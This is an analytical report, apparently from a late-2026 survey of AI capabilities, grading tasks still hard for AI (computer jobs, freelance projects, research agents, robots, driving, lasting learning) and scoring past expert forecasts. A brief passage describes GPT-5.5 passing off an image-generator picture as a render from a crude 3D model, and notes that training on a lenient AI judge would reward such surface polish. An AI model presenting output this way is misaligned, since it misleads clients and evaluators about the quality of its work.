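A large gain from modest effort is a sign that a task has been neglected. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra-type models controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let the same model adjust speeds and send several commands at once, they succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the low first score was clearly not due to a limit of the model.

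Slow progress is harder to detect, especially when scores are close to zero. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent completed 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 later completed 10 (4.17%), but four extra successes could easily be luck. By July 2026 the best agent had completed about 38 (15.8%), a gain too large to be luck.

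Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has a second measure, in which people compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and pick the one closer to completion. It reports that newer models consistently ranked above older ones on this measure, even while almost all of them failed outright. This was an early sign that progress had not stalled at 4%.

Gradual improvement may also be the normal pattern for office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that most progress was continuous and broad, with little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks.

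A task has therefore stalled if it passes all of these checks:

- At least two dated scores, from the same test under the same rules, are far below the ceiling and no further apart than chance allows.
- Partial credit is flat too.
- People can do the test items.
- Several teams have made a serious attempt.

The first check corresponds to what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. If a test is new, evaluators can run older and newer models on it instead of waiting for later results.

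A task can also fall between the map's grades if its score is low and rising steadily but still more than two years from reaching the bar. Such a task belongs under "still exceptionally hard", with a note that its score is rising.

### Long computer jobs, completed in full

Few OSWorld 2.0 results since June are directly comparable with the 20.6% reported at launch. An August revision changed some tasks and grading, and many developers publish only partial-credit scores. For example, the 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a partial-credit score on a subset of the tasks. The table uses late-November data from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a tracker of published results.

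| System | Completed in full | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, also a co-author |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, with its own harness |
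| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Opus 5 gives the fairest comparison with June because Snorkel doesn't sell the model and used the same budget of 500 steps. Its score is 10.8 points higher. With 108 jobs, treating the runs as separate samples gives a standard error of about 6 points for that gap, so the rise alone falls just short of the usual 95% threshold. But partial credit also rose by 13.5 points, and systems from several companies now beat June's best, so the improvement is very probably real.

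If the rise took the whole period from June to late November, full completion would reach 90% in early 2029, whether it grows linearly or its odds grow at a constant rate. Steel.dev doesn't date the runs, so the rise may have been faster. Including Fable 5.1's score would make the projected date much earlier, but some of its lead may come from something other than the model.

More steps, thinking or spending doesn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the jobs whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned more partial credit with maximum thinking than with medium (41.5% against 33.9%) but finished slightly fewer jobs. Opus 4.7, however, benefited from a larger budget. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists 4.6% for a run that cost about $1,030, and Steel.dev lists 13.9% for one that cost about $3,870.

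Agents usually fail because they forget a condition in the instructions, overlook an email that arrives halfway through, guess when they should ask the user, or skip the final check. Few failures come from basic clicking or coding. Agents use less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. On the longest tasks, the full completion rate falls towards zero, though agents still earn high partial credit.

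A different harness can change the task being tested. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent type commands as well as click, which most of the official baselines don't allow. The same model also simulates the user who answers the agent's questions. These results may help someone building an agent, but they don't extend the June trend.

### Paid freelance projects

The RLI projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project took them 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human judges decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Agreement between judges is about 94%.

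The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months reflects better models and a better setup. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes budgets of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Under these conditions GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so the model clearly mattered. Nobody has published an old model's score in the new setup, which would separate the two effects. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%.)

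The score would reach 90% in late 2027 if the odds of success kept growing at a constant rate, but not until early 2030 if the score rose linearly. The better setup probably inflated the rate of improvement, so the later date deserves some weight, and the task stays under "still exceptionally hard".

A 90% threshold may also be too strict. Nobody seems to have measured how often one professional's work would match another's, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had previously accepted. With a 50% threshold, the dates would be early 2027 and spring 2028, and the right grade would be "approaching solution".

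At launch, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7% and technical problems such as corrupt files in 17.6% (a project could have several faults). By July the work looked better, but the Center for AI Safety considers none of its three published Fable 5 examples acceptable as finished work. In one, a redesigned engagement ring, the prongs that hold the stone were still crude.

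Projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI systems. They fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but can finish some digital art in minutes when it would take a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore can't predict when this kind of work will be solved.

Even a high score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. The index leaves out projects that need conversations with a client, which is how a designer finds out what the client wants. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

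### Open-ended research

Research agents can now do most of the engineering in an AI study, but they don't yet produce studies worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent was given the central question of a paper that was not yet public and the paper's authors reviewed the result. The agent could not have seen the answer in its training data, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

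The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and a separate allowance for graphics processors. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

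Both agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' first approaches, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent even half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

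Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents did not. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only software fault they couldn't resolve was in the harness.

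Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness gave much the same result, so the failures were not peculiar to one model. Three failures in three runs are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, by the usual 95% standard. The reviews are more informative than the count because they show that the papers were nowhere near acceptance. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is badly needed because there are no results from a later date to compare yet.

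This result is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 35% for research tasks of four to eight hours, because those tasks are much shorter and don't require an agent to decide what would make a worthwhile paper.

### Household robots and driving

Household work illustrates Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, released AA-Robotics-Sim on 25 November. In this test, nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands, while separate software keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs per task and can save instructions for itself before being tested in unfamiliar rooms.

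Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for steering a robot around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

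Older and newer models took this test together, so its results can show where progress has occurred. The average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 46.1 for September's GPT-6 Astra to 71.0 for November's GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 57.5 for Fable 5.2. Laundry scores stayed at zero throughout. Progress on laundry seems to have stalled while the rest of the field improves quickly, although two or three months is a short period.

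The test covers only general language models in a simulation. Systems trained specifically on robot movement might grasp objects much better, and a real kitchen might be harder. Nobody seems to have published a success rate from a fair sample of real, unfamiliar homes. Until somebody measures one, household work belongs under "still exceptionally hard" for lack of a sound test. The OECD's level 2 rating for robotics in 2024 can't substitute for that measurement because it is an expert judgement about other machines.

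Driverless taxis carry passengers on ordinary streets, but only in areas their operators have chosen and mapped first. A good record there doesn't show how well the same car would drive in an unmapped town, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for driving outside mapped areas.

Such figures take a lot of driving to collect because the required reliability is so high. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier, an operator would need roughly 250 million miles without a death, all driven in the new places. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so their rates can be measured sooner, but they only cover less serious failures.

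### Learning after deployment

A language model's training normally ends before its release. If the model finds on Monday that a client's invoices always contain the same mistake, it can't use that finding on Tuesday unless the harness has saved it and includes it in the model's input. Developers can train a new model on records of past work, but it arrives months later.

Saved notes can improve a model's performance a lot. The robot models wrote themselves instructions during practice, and better memory between moves raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6%. But notes work best for facts and procedures that can be put into words. They work less well for skills such as gripping a wet plate, and a long job can produce more notes than a model can use well.

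A proper test of lasting learning would keep a system in one job for several months, with the same model and harness, and measure whether it repeats its mistakes less often. New employees could serve as the human baseline. Without a public test of this kind, we grade lasting learning "still exceptionally hard", as much because evidence is missing as because systems have failed.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

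AI systems are better at ranking pieces of work than at deciding whether one is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched the human one on older models. The judge then assessed two models it had not seen before. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

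One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, so it needs some of the same computer skills as the worker.

In a related case from Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and the human experts agreed with it. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

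On a test about spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, and 91%, if every question is equally hard for it. The score measures reliability, but it doesn't show whether the model can flag its doubtful answers.

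### Why these tasks are hard

Researchers propose four main causes, and each fits some of the tasks better than others.

Some tasks are still hard because there is little training data for them. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and code, but far less about physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a plate. Even office work leaves few public examples. *OSWorld 2.0* found that companies rarely share complete workflows because they contain sensitive data or depend on private tools. Public material is mostly beginners' tutorials. Developers can at least partly fix this by paying for examples. The tasks in GDPx came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies.

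**Slow or expensive feedback makes some tasks harder to learn.** A program can check code in seconds, so a model can practise coding millions of times. A client needs time to review an animation, and one attempt at a research paper took six days. The AI judge's mistakes make this worse, because a model trained on its scores would learn to produce attractive pictures that lack substance.

Accumulating errors could explain why success collapses on long workflows. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per job on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 31.4% of the jobs. If every action could independently ruin the job, that rate would mean a fatal error about once in 275 actions. Finishing 90% of the jobs would require an error rate of about one in 3,000. This explanation doesn't fit the freelance projects, where success didn't fall with length. Human hours may be a poor guide to the number of steps an AI needs,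 and an early mistake matters less when an agent can discard a bad draft.

**Missing memory.** Agents on OSWorld 2.0 lost track of conditions they had read at the start, and both research agents exceeded a page limit they had been told about. A longer memory alone might not fix this, because the agent also has to recognise which remembered details matter now.

None of these fully explains the research results. The agents had working experiments, time to spare and written criticism of their main faults. They seem to have lacked judgement about when to start again, although the collaborators on the study disagree about what to call it.

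### Have language models made no progress on the missing abilities?

Some critics claim that language models have made no progress on the abilities that matter most for general intelligence. They list hierarchical planning (splitting a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller steps), continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. In their view, benchmark scores are rising because models have absorbed more text, and each missing ability needs a scientific advance whose timing nobody can predict. The table compares the claim with the available figures.

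| Ability | Evidence of progress | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% to 31.4% | Completion is near zero on the longest jobs |
| Continual learning | Notes and practice runs improve later attempts | The model itself doesn't change |
| Data efficiency | Models solve new grid puzzles from a few examples | They first need vast amounts of training data |
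| Generalisation | ARC-AGI-3, with unfamiliar games, rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the Standard harness | Small changes to familiar programming tasks lower scores |
| Reliability | METR's 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to over 3 hours in about a year | Few results at 99% |

Models have made progress in planning, generalisation and reliability, unless one dismisses all of these tests. Whether they have become more data-efficient depends on whether one counts the data used to train them. A trained model can learn a new puzzle from only three examples, but it needed far more language than a child does to reach that point. Critics who see no progress are closest to right about continual learning, where the gains come from the software around the model.

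The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that progress on an ability doesn't mean AI has enough of it for a given job. A rise from 20.6% to 31.4% still leaves about two thirds of the jobs unfinished. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls current capabilities "jagged" and lists weaknesses that match the failures above, in reasoning about physical space and in recovering from basic errors during long workflows.

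Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data, predict the important features of what happens next rather than every pixel, and use those predictions to plan.

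LeCun has also argued that errors doom any system that writes text one small piece at a time, because they compound as they do in a job with many steps. If each piece had a 0.1% chance of going irreparably wrong, a text of 10,000 pieces would be entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts.

The usual reply is that errors can be repaired. This holds in mathematics, where a reasoning model can notice a bad step, go back and try another. Scores such as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be impossible if one stray word always spoiled a long solution. The reply is less convincing when an agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending the wrong email or breaking a dish.

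Defenders of language models also point out that many current models train on images as well as text, and that a harness can supply memory and tools. LeCun's supporters could answer that defenders who cite these additions are conceding his point about text alone. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a language model. Mapping capabilities doesn't require settling that question, because the grade goes to whatever system does the task.

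The evidence about the physical world favours LeCun for now. The models in the robot test could plan a route and write working code, but they failed when they had to pick things up. If newer language models can load a washing machine without a different kind of training, that would count against him.

### The grades

The "Basis" column separates measured failure from missing evidence. "Rising" means that scores are improving but probably won't reach the bar within two years.

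| Task | Best evidence | Basis | Grade | Date of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long computer jobs, completed in full | OSWorld 2.0, 31.4%, up from 20.6% | Measured, rising | Still exceptionally hard | November 2026 | Medium |
| Paid freelance projects, 90% bar | RLI, 15.8%, up from 2.5% | Measured, rising | Still exceptionally hard | July 2026 | Low |
| Long professional tasks | GDPx, 12% | One date only | No grade | November 2026 | – |
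| Open-ended AI research | Two papers, scored 2 and 1 out of 6 | Clear failures, but too few to give a rate | Still exceptionally hard | August 2026 | Medium |
| Loading laundry, simulated robot | No items loaded by any of nine models | Measured, flat | Still exceptionally hard | November 2026 | Medium |
| Household work in unfamiliar homes | Grasping failures in simulation | No sound test | Still exceptionally hard | November 2026 | Low |
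| Driving outside mapped service areas | No comparable public figures | No sound test | Still exceptionally hard | November 2026 | Low |
| Learning lastingly after deployment | Gains from notes, none in the model itself | No sound test | Still exceptionally hard | November 2026 | Medium |
| Knowing when open-ended work is wrong | AI judge accepted over twice as many projects as people did | No sound test | Still exceptionally hard | July 2026 | Low |

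## How past maps compare with what happened

Grades such as "approaching solution" are partly forecasts, so the best way to judge how far to trust them is to check old ones. The most useful old set dates from 2016, when machine-learning researchers estimated how long AI would need to do each of 32 tasks. Their estimates ranged from 3 years for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds to 43 years for publishable mathematical research.

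### How to score an old map

The scorer first establishes the map's date, since a forecast of "in six years" can't be checked without one. The scorer then restates each entry so that two people would agree on whether it has happened, and finds the date when someone first did it in public. Each error is recorded with its direction, because a map that puts one task five years too early and another five years too late has an average error of zero even though both forecasts are wrong.

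Restating the entries is the hard part. One entry covers StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. When Grace (2016) asked the public to suggest tasks for the survey, her draft entry was to beat the best human players "with a human-like limit on moves per second". The final wording, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, drops that limit and requires a system to beat the best players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey's forecast, which gave this an even chance of happening within six years, by mid-2022.

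In December 2018 AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the strongest StarCraft II professionals, by five games to nil, as DeepMind (2019) announced the next month. In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) described a newer version that saw the game through a camera view, had stricter limits on its actions, and played at Grandmaster level. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* places it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers, so about 135 people could have been as good or better. The task came three and a half years sooner than forecast if beating one top professional is enough, but AlphaStar hadn't done it if the task means beating the very best half the time.

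The survey also asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can check whether DeepMind, for example, could have beaten the very best players with another year's work, so scorers have to rely on what has been done publicly. This makes some tasks seem to have become feasible later than they did. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey in 2019 avoided the problem by asking when a task would be achieved and made public.

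### What became of the 2016 forecasts

Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. A random group of 24 to 52 people considered each task. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

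The two forms of the question gave different results, though they should have agreed. People asked when there would be an even chance of an AI-written Top 40 song gave a median answer of 10 years, but those asked for the chance of such a song within 10 years gave a median of only 27.5%, not 50%.

Individuals also disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists the 2016 answers of one group of 14 people on how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of being able to fold laundry, which ranged from 1 to 100. For the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, 18 people gave answers from 5 years to 1,000, so that group's median of 35 years is only a rough summary of their opinions.

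The table shows nine of the tasks, with dates counted from mid-2016.

| Task | Date of an even chance | What happened | The task came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | Mid-2019 | Agents still well behind good players in December 2022 | At least 3½ years later |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker in 2019 | About on time |
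| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not shown by February 2023 | At least a year later |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | Beat one top professional in December 2018, but not the very best | Sooner or later, depending on the reading |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | Spring 2024 | Done by February 2023 | At least a year sooner |
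| Write simple algorithms in Python | Summer 2024 | Done by February 2023 | About 1½ years sooner, or more |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Early 2028 | Done by February 2023 | About 5 years sooner, or more |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | Mid-2049 | Hard to judge from the wording | – |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | Spring 2050 | Very probably feasible by September 2026 | Over 20 years sooner |

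The first task the researchers expected AI to achieve was beating people at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down block towers with a catapult. An annual competition had the same goal, but people were still undefeated in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. AI did not beat them in 2019 either, although the organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019), had raised the possibility in *AI meets Angry Birds* that July, just as the forecast fell due. The University of Bamberg announced its team's title that year in *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* but acknowledged that beating human champions would take some time yet. The organisers, quoted in the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022), said that none of the agents "comes close to good human players" and that no agent based on deep learning had reached a semi-final.

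One plausible explanation is that large laboratories neglected Angry Birds and left it to university teams, while DeepMind spent years on StarCraft. If a large laboratory could have won within a year of trying, the task was "feasible" all along and the researchers were right. The survey's wording makes this impossible to rule out.

The evidence on the Putnam is indirect. No system had matched the best entrants by February 2023. By September 2026, AI had nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are much harder, though the Putnam also requires written proofs. For a forecast of 2050 to be right, AI systems would have to remain unable to write good proofs for undergraduate-level problems for another two decades, which is hard to believe.

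The bestseller entry requires a novel or short story "good enough" to make the bestseller list. Sales also depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing, so making the list is an unreliable measure of a book's quality. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected an AI-written bestseller before 2030, about twenty years earlier than the 2016 estimate.

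### Counting errors in both directions

Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged all 32 tasks as of February 2023. He allowed laboratories a year to build whatever was feasible, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what was public after 6.5 years. He used only answers from people who had named years, so his dates differ slightly from those in the table above.

He estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9 tasks would be done by then, and he counted 10. The forecasts look less accurate when his verdicts are sorted by what the researchers had expected of each task.

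| Researchers' forecast for 5.5 years | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (8 tasks) | 4 | 4 |
| Below 50% (24 tasks) | 6 | 18 |

Only four of the eight tasks that were due had been achieved. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six tasks came early: transcription, writing Python, showing a scene from a new angle, explaining the moves in a game, and two kinds of question answering. The total was close to the forecast because the early tasks roughly offset the late ones. Levermore concludes that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

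He also calculated a Brier score (lower is better) for the researchers' forecasts and got 0.21. Giving every task a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A tougher comparison is to give all 32 tasks a 28% chance, which matches the total of 9 that the researchers expected but doesn't predict which tasks will come first. That would have scored 0.22.

The researchers' ordering was somewhat informative, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random gives a worse average score, about 0.27 (Levermore tried a single shuffle, which scored 0.31). But they lost most of that advantage on the six early tasks, which account for about 70% of the total error. Levermore's method gives each of these a 10% chance. Part of the error comes from his rounding, which counts any chance between 10% and 50% as 10%.

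Levermore found that the score gets worse if every date moves 1.5 times later (0.27) or sooner (0.29), and took this as a sign that the forecasts were not generally too early or too late. But the test is fairly crude, because many people answered with round numbers such as 5 years, and even a small shift moves all of those answers across the 5.5-year line at once.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. He accepted that AI could explain its moves in any game well enough to satisfy a layman, which seems generous. Soon after publishing, he changed his mind on that task and on StarCraft, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. With only 32 tasks, reversing the verdict on a single 10% forecast can change the score by that much.

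### How the researchers moved their dates

Later surveys repeated the 32 questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers from 2022 and 2023. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average remaining wait fell by about two years. Some of these dates may be for tasks AI could already do, because the 2023 survey asked about every task again.

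The surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the researchers gave this an even chance by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round.

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier over eight years of surveys, with most of the change after 2022. This shows that researchers now think the 2016 date was too late, but not that they are right. The wording of the question changes the date even more. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of all occupations, the date was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, but the date for such machines was 56 years earlier.

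Survey results also depend on who responds. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. A bias in the other direction is also possible. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from.

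### Lists that give no dates

Some old maps have no forecasts to score, only a claim about what was unsolved. In 2006 the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell listed nine open problems in his field. A later review on a personal website counts four as solved, in the loose sense that practical systems now exist where none did before:

- using unlabelled data to improve learning from labelled examples
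- transferring what a system learns on one task to related tasks
- combining data mining with privacy
- merging computer perception with machine learning

It finds minor or partial progress on four others and calls one unsolved.

These results depend a lot on the form of the question. Mitchell asked whether unlabelled data can help, and one good demonstration settles that. He also asked for the best strategy for a system that gathers its own training data, but no result could show that a better strategy doesn't exist. A third question, about when to use which learning algorithm, lost some of its importance because the transformer design came to dominate the field. A scorer needs a separate mark for questions like this, since "solved" and "unsolved" would both be misleading.

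Mitchell's list included the unsolved problem of how to build a never-ending learner. Twenty years later, lasting learning after deployment is still exceptionally hard, so the list included at least one problem that has lasted.

The five-class list in the online encyclopedia has a different fault, because old grades remain there as if they were current. Among the tasks on which it ranks AI below most people, it still has:

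- walking steadily on two legs (2017)
- speech recognition, "nearly equal to human performance" (2017)
- many tests of fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about unfamiliar problems (2020)
- Angry Birds (2020)

Levermore counted human-level transcription as done by early 2023, so the speech entry is probably wrong. The fluid intelligence entry looks badly out of date, given how far scores on the ARC grid puzzles have risen since 2020. The Angry Birds entry was still right at the end of 2022. An old date is therefore a reason to recheck an entry, but it doesn't show that the grade has changed.

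### Rules for predicting what will be hard

If a simple rule could predict which tasks will be hard for AI, mapmakers would depend less on surveys. The best-known candidate is Moravec's paradox, that machines struggle with what people find easy. The researchers surveyed in 2016 contradicted it when they expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. Moravec's paradox would have been more accurate on that pair of tasks.

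The paradox's record is less impressive across the whole survey. None of the three tasks that need a robot body (laundry, assembling LEGO sets and running a 5 km race) had happened by February 2023. This is weak support, because there's a 31% chance that none of three tasks picked at random from the 32 had happened. Some versions of the paradox rest on evolution, and hold that machines do worst at skills that natural selection has refined for a very long time. Hearing and sight are also such skills, but AI learned to transcribe speech and group images before it learned many tasks that people find difficult, so the paradox has predicted progress in manual skills better than progress in perception.

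AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed that AI can automate "now or in the near future" almost anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. He called this a highly imperfect rule of thumb. It fits transcription, but it fits less well with recognising a platypus after seeing one picture of one. People can do that at a glance, but Levermore still marked it as not done in 2023. Robots also still often fail at picking up a plate, which takes people hardly any thought.

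The rule can't be scored strictly because "near future" has no date. It also doesn't cover tasks that take longer than a second. One second is not a limit on what AI can do, since AI systems now do many software tasks that take people hours. METR's time horizons develop the same idea but replace one second with a measured task length. Like the rule, they work better for some kinds of task than for others.

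A third idea comes from theoretical computer science. Researchers informally call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving the whole of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gave the term a formal definition on the model of NP-completeness, a standard way of classifying hard computing problems. He starts with a "human oracle", an imaginary device that returns the answer a person would give. A problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

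1. The human oracle can solve C.
2. An efficient procedure (one that runs in polynomial time) can convert every other problem that the human oracle can solve into C.

A machine that solves C can solve all the others by first converting each one into C. An unrestricted Turing test is the usual example, because the examiner can pose any problem that can be written as text.

This definition makes all AI-complete problems equally hard, so it can't rank the tasks on a capability map. Nobody has worked out a conversion for most real tasks, and some, such as laundry, involve more than text input and output. The definition also requires a full solution, whereas users care about systems that work 80% or 99% of the time. One reader who replied to Grace's 2016 call for tasks considered natural language understanding AI-complete, but thought it might be much easier within a narrow subject. Capability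 maps rate the difficulty of tasks like this narrower version, but the definition doesn't measure how much easier they are.

Some jumps also come from a new way of using a system, which no rule about the task itself could predict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

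### Do forecasters lean one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on recent benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

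The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the institute says it will still resolve the question at 33% or more. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI had solved before. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%, so the forecast may not have been far wrong about the models' ability, even though it was wrong about the score.

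The panel's next miss doesn't depend on such a small test. From 20 April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's best 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the rise that experts expected over eight months had come within three weeks.

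Overestimates of progress are easiest to find among people who expected it to be very fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in early 2025 by five researchers at the AI Futures Project, described AI overtaking people at a wide range of mental work by 2027. Its authors graded their predictions in February 2026. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they put actual progress at about two thirds of the pace they had expected and moved their date for artificial general intelligence to between 2029 and 2032. At that pace, an advance they expected to take 30 months would take 45.

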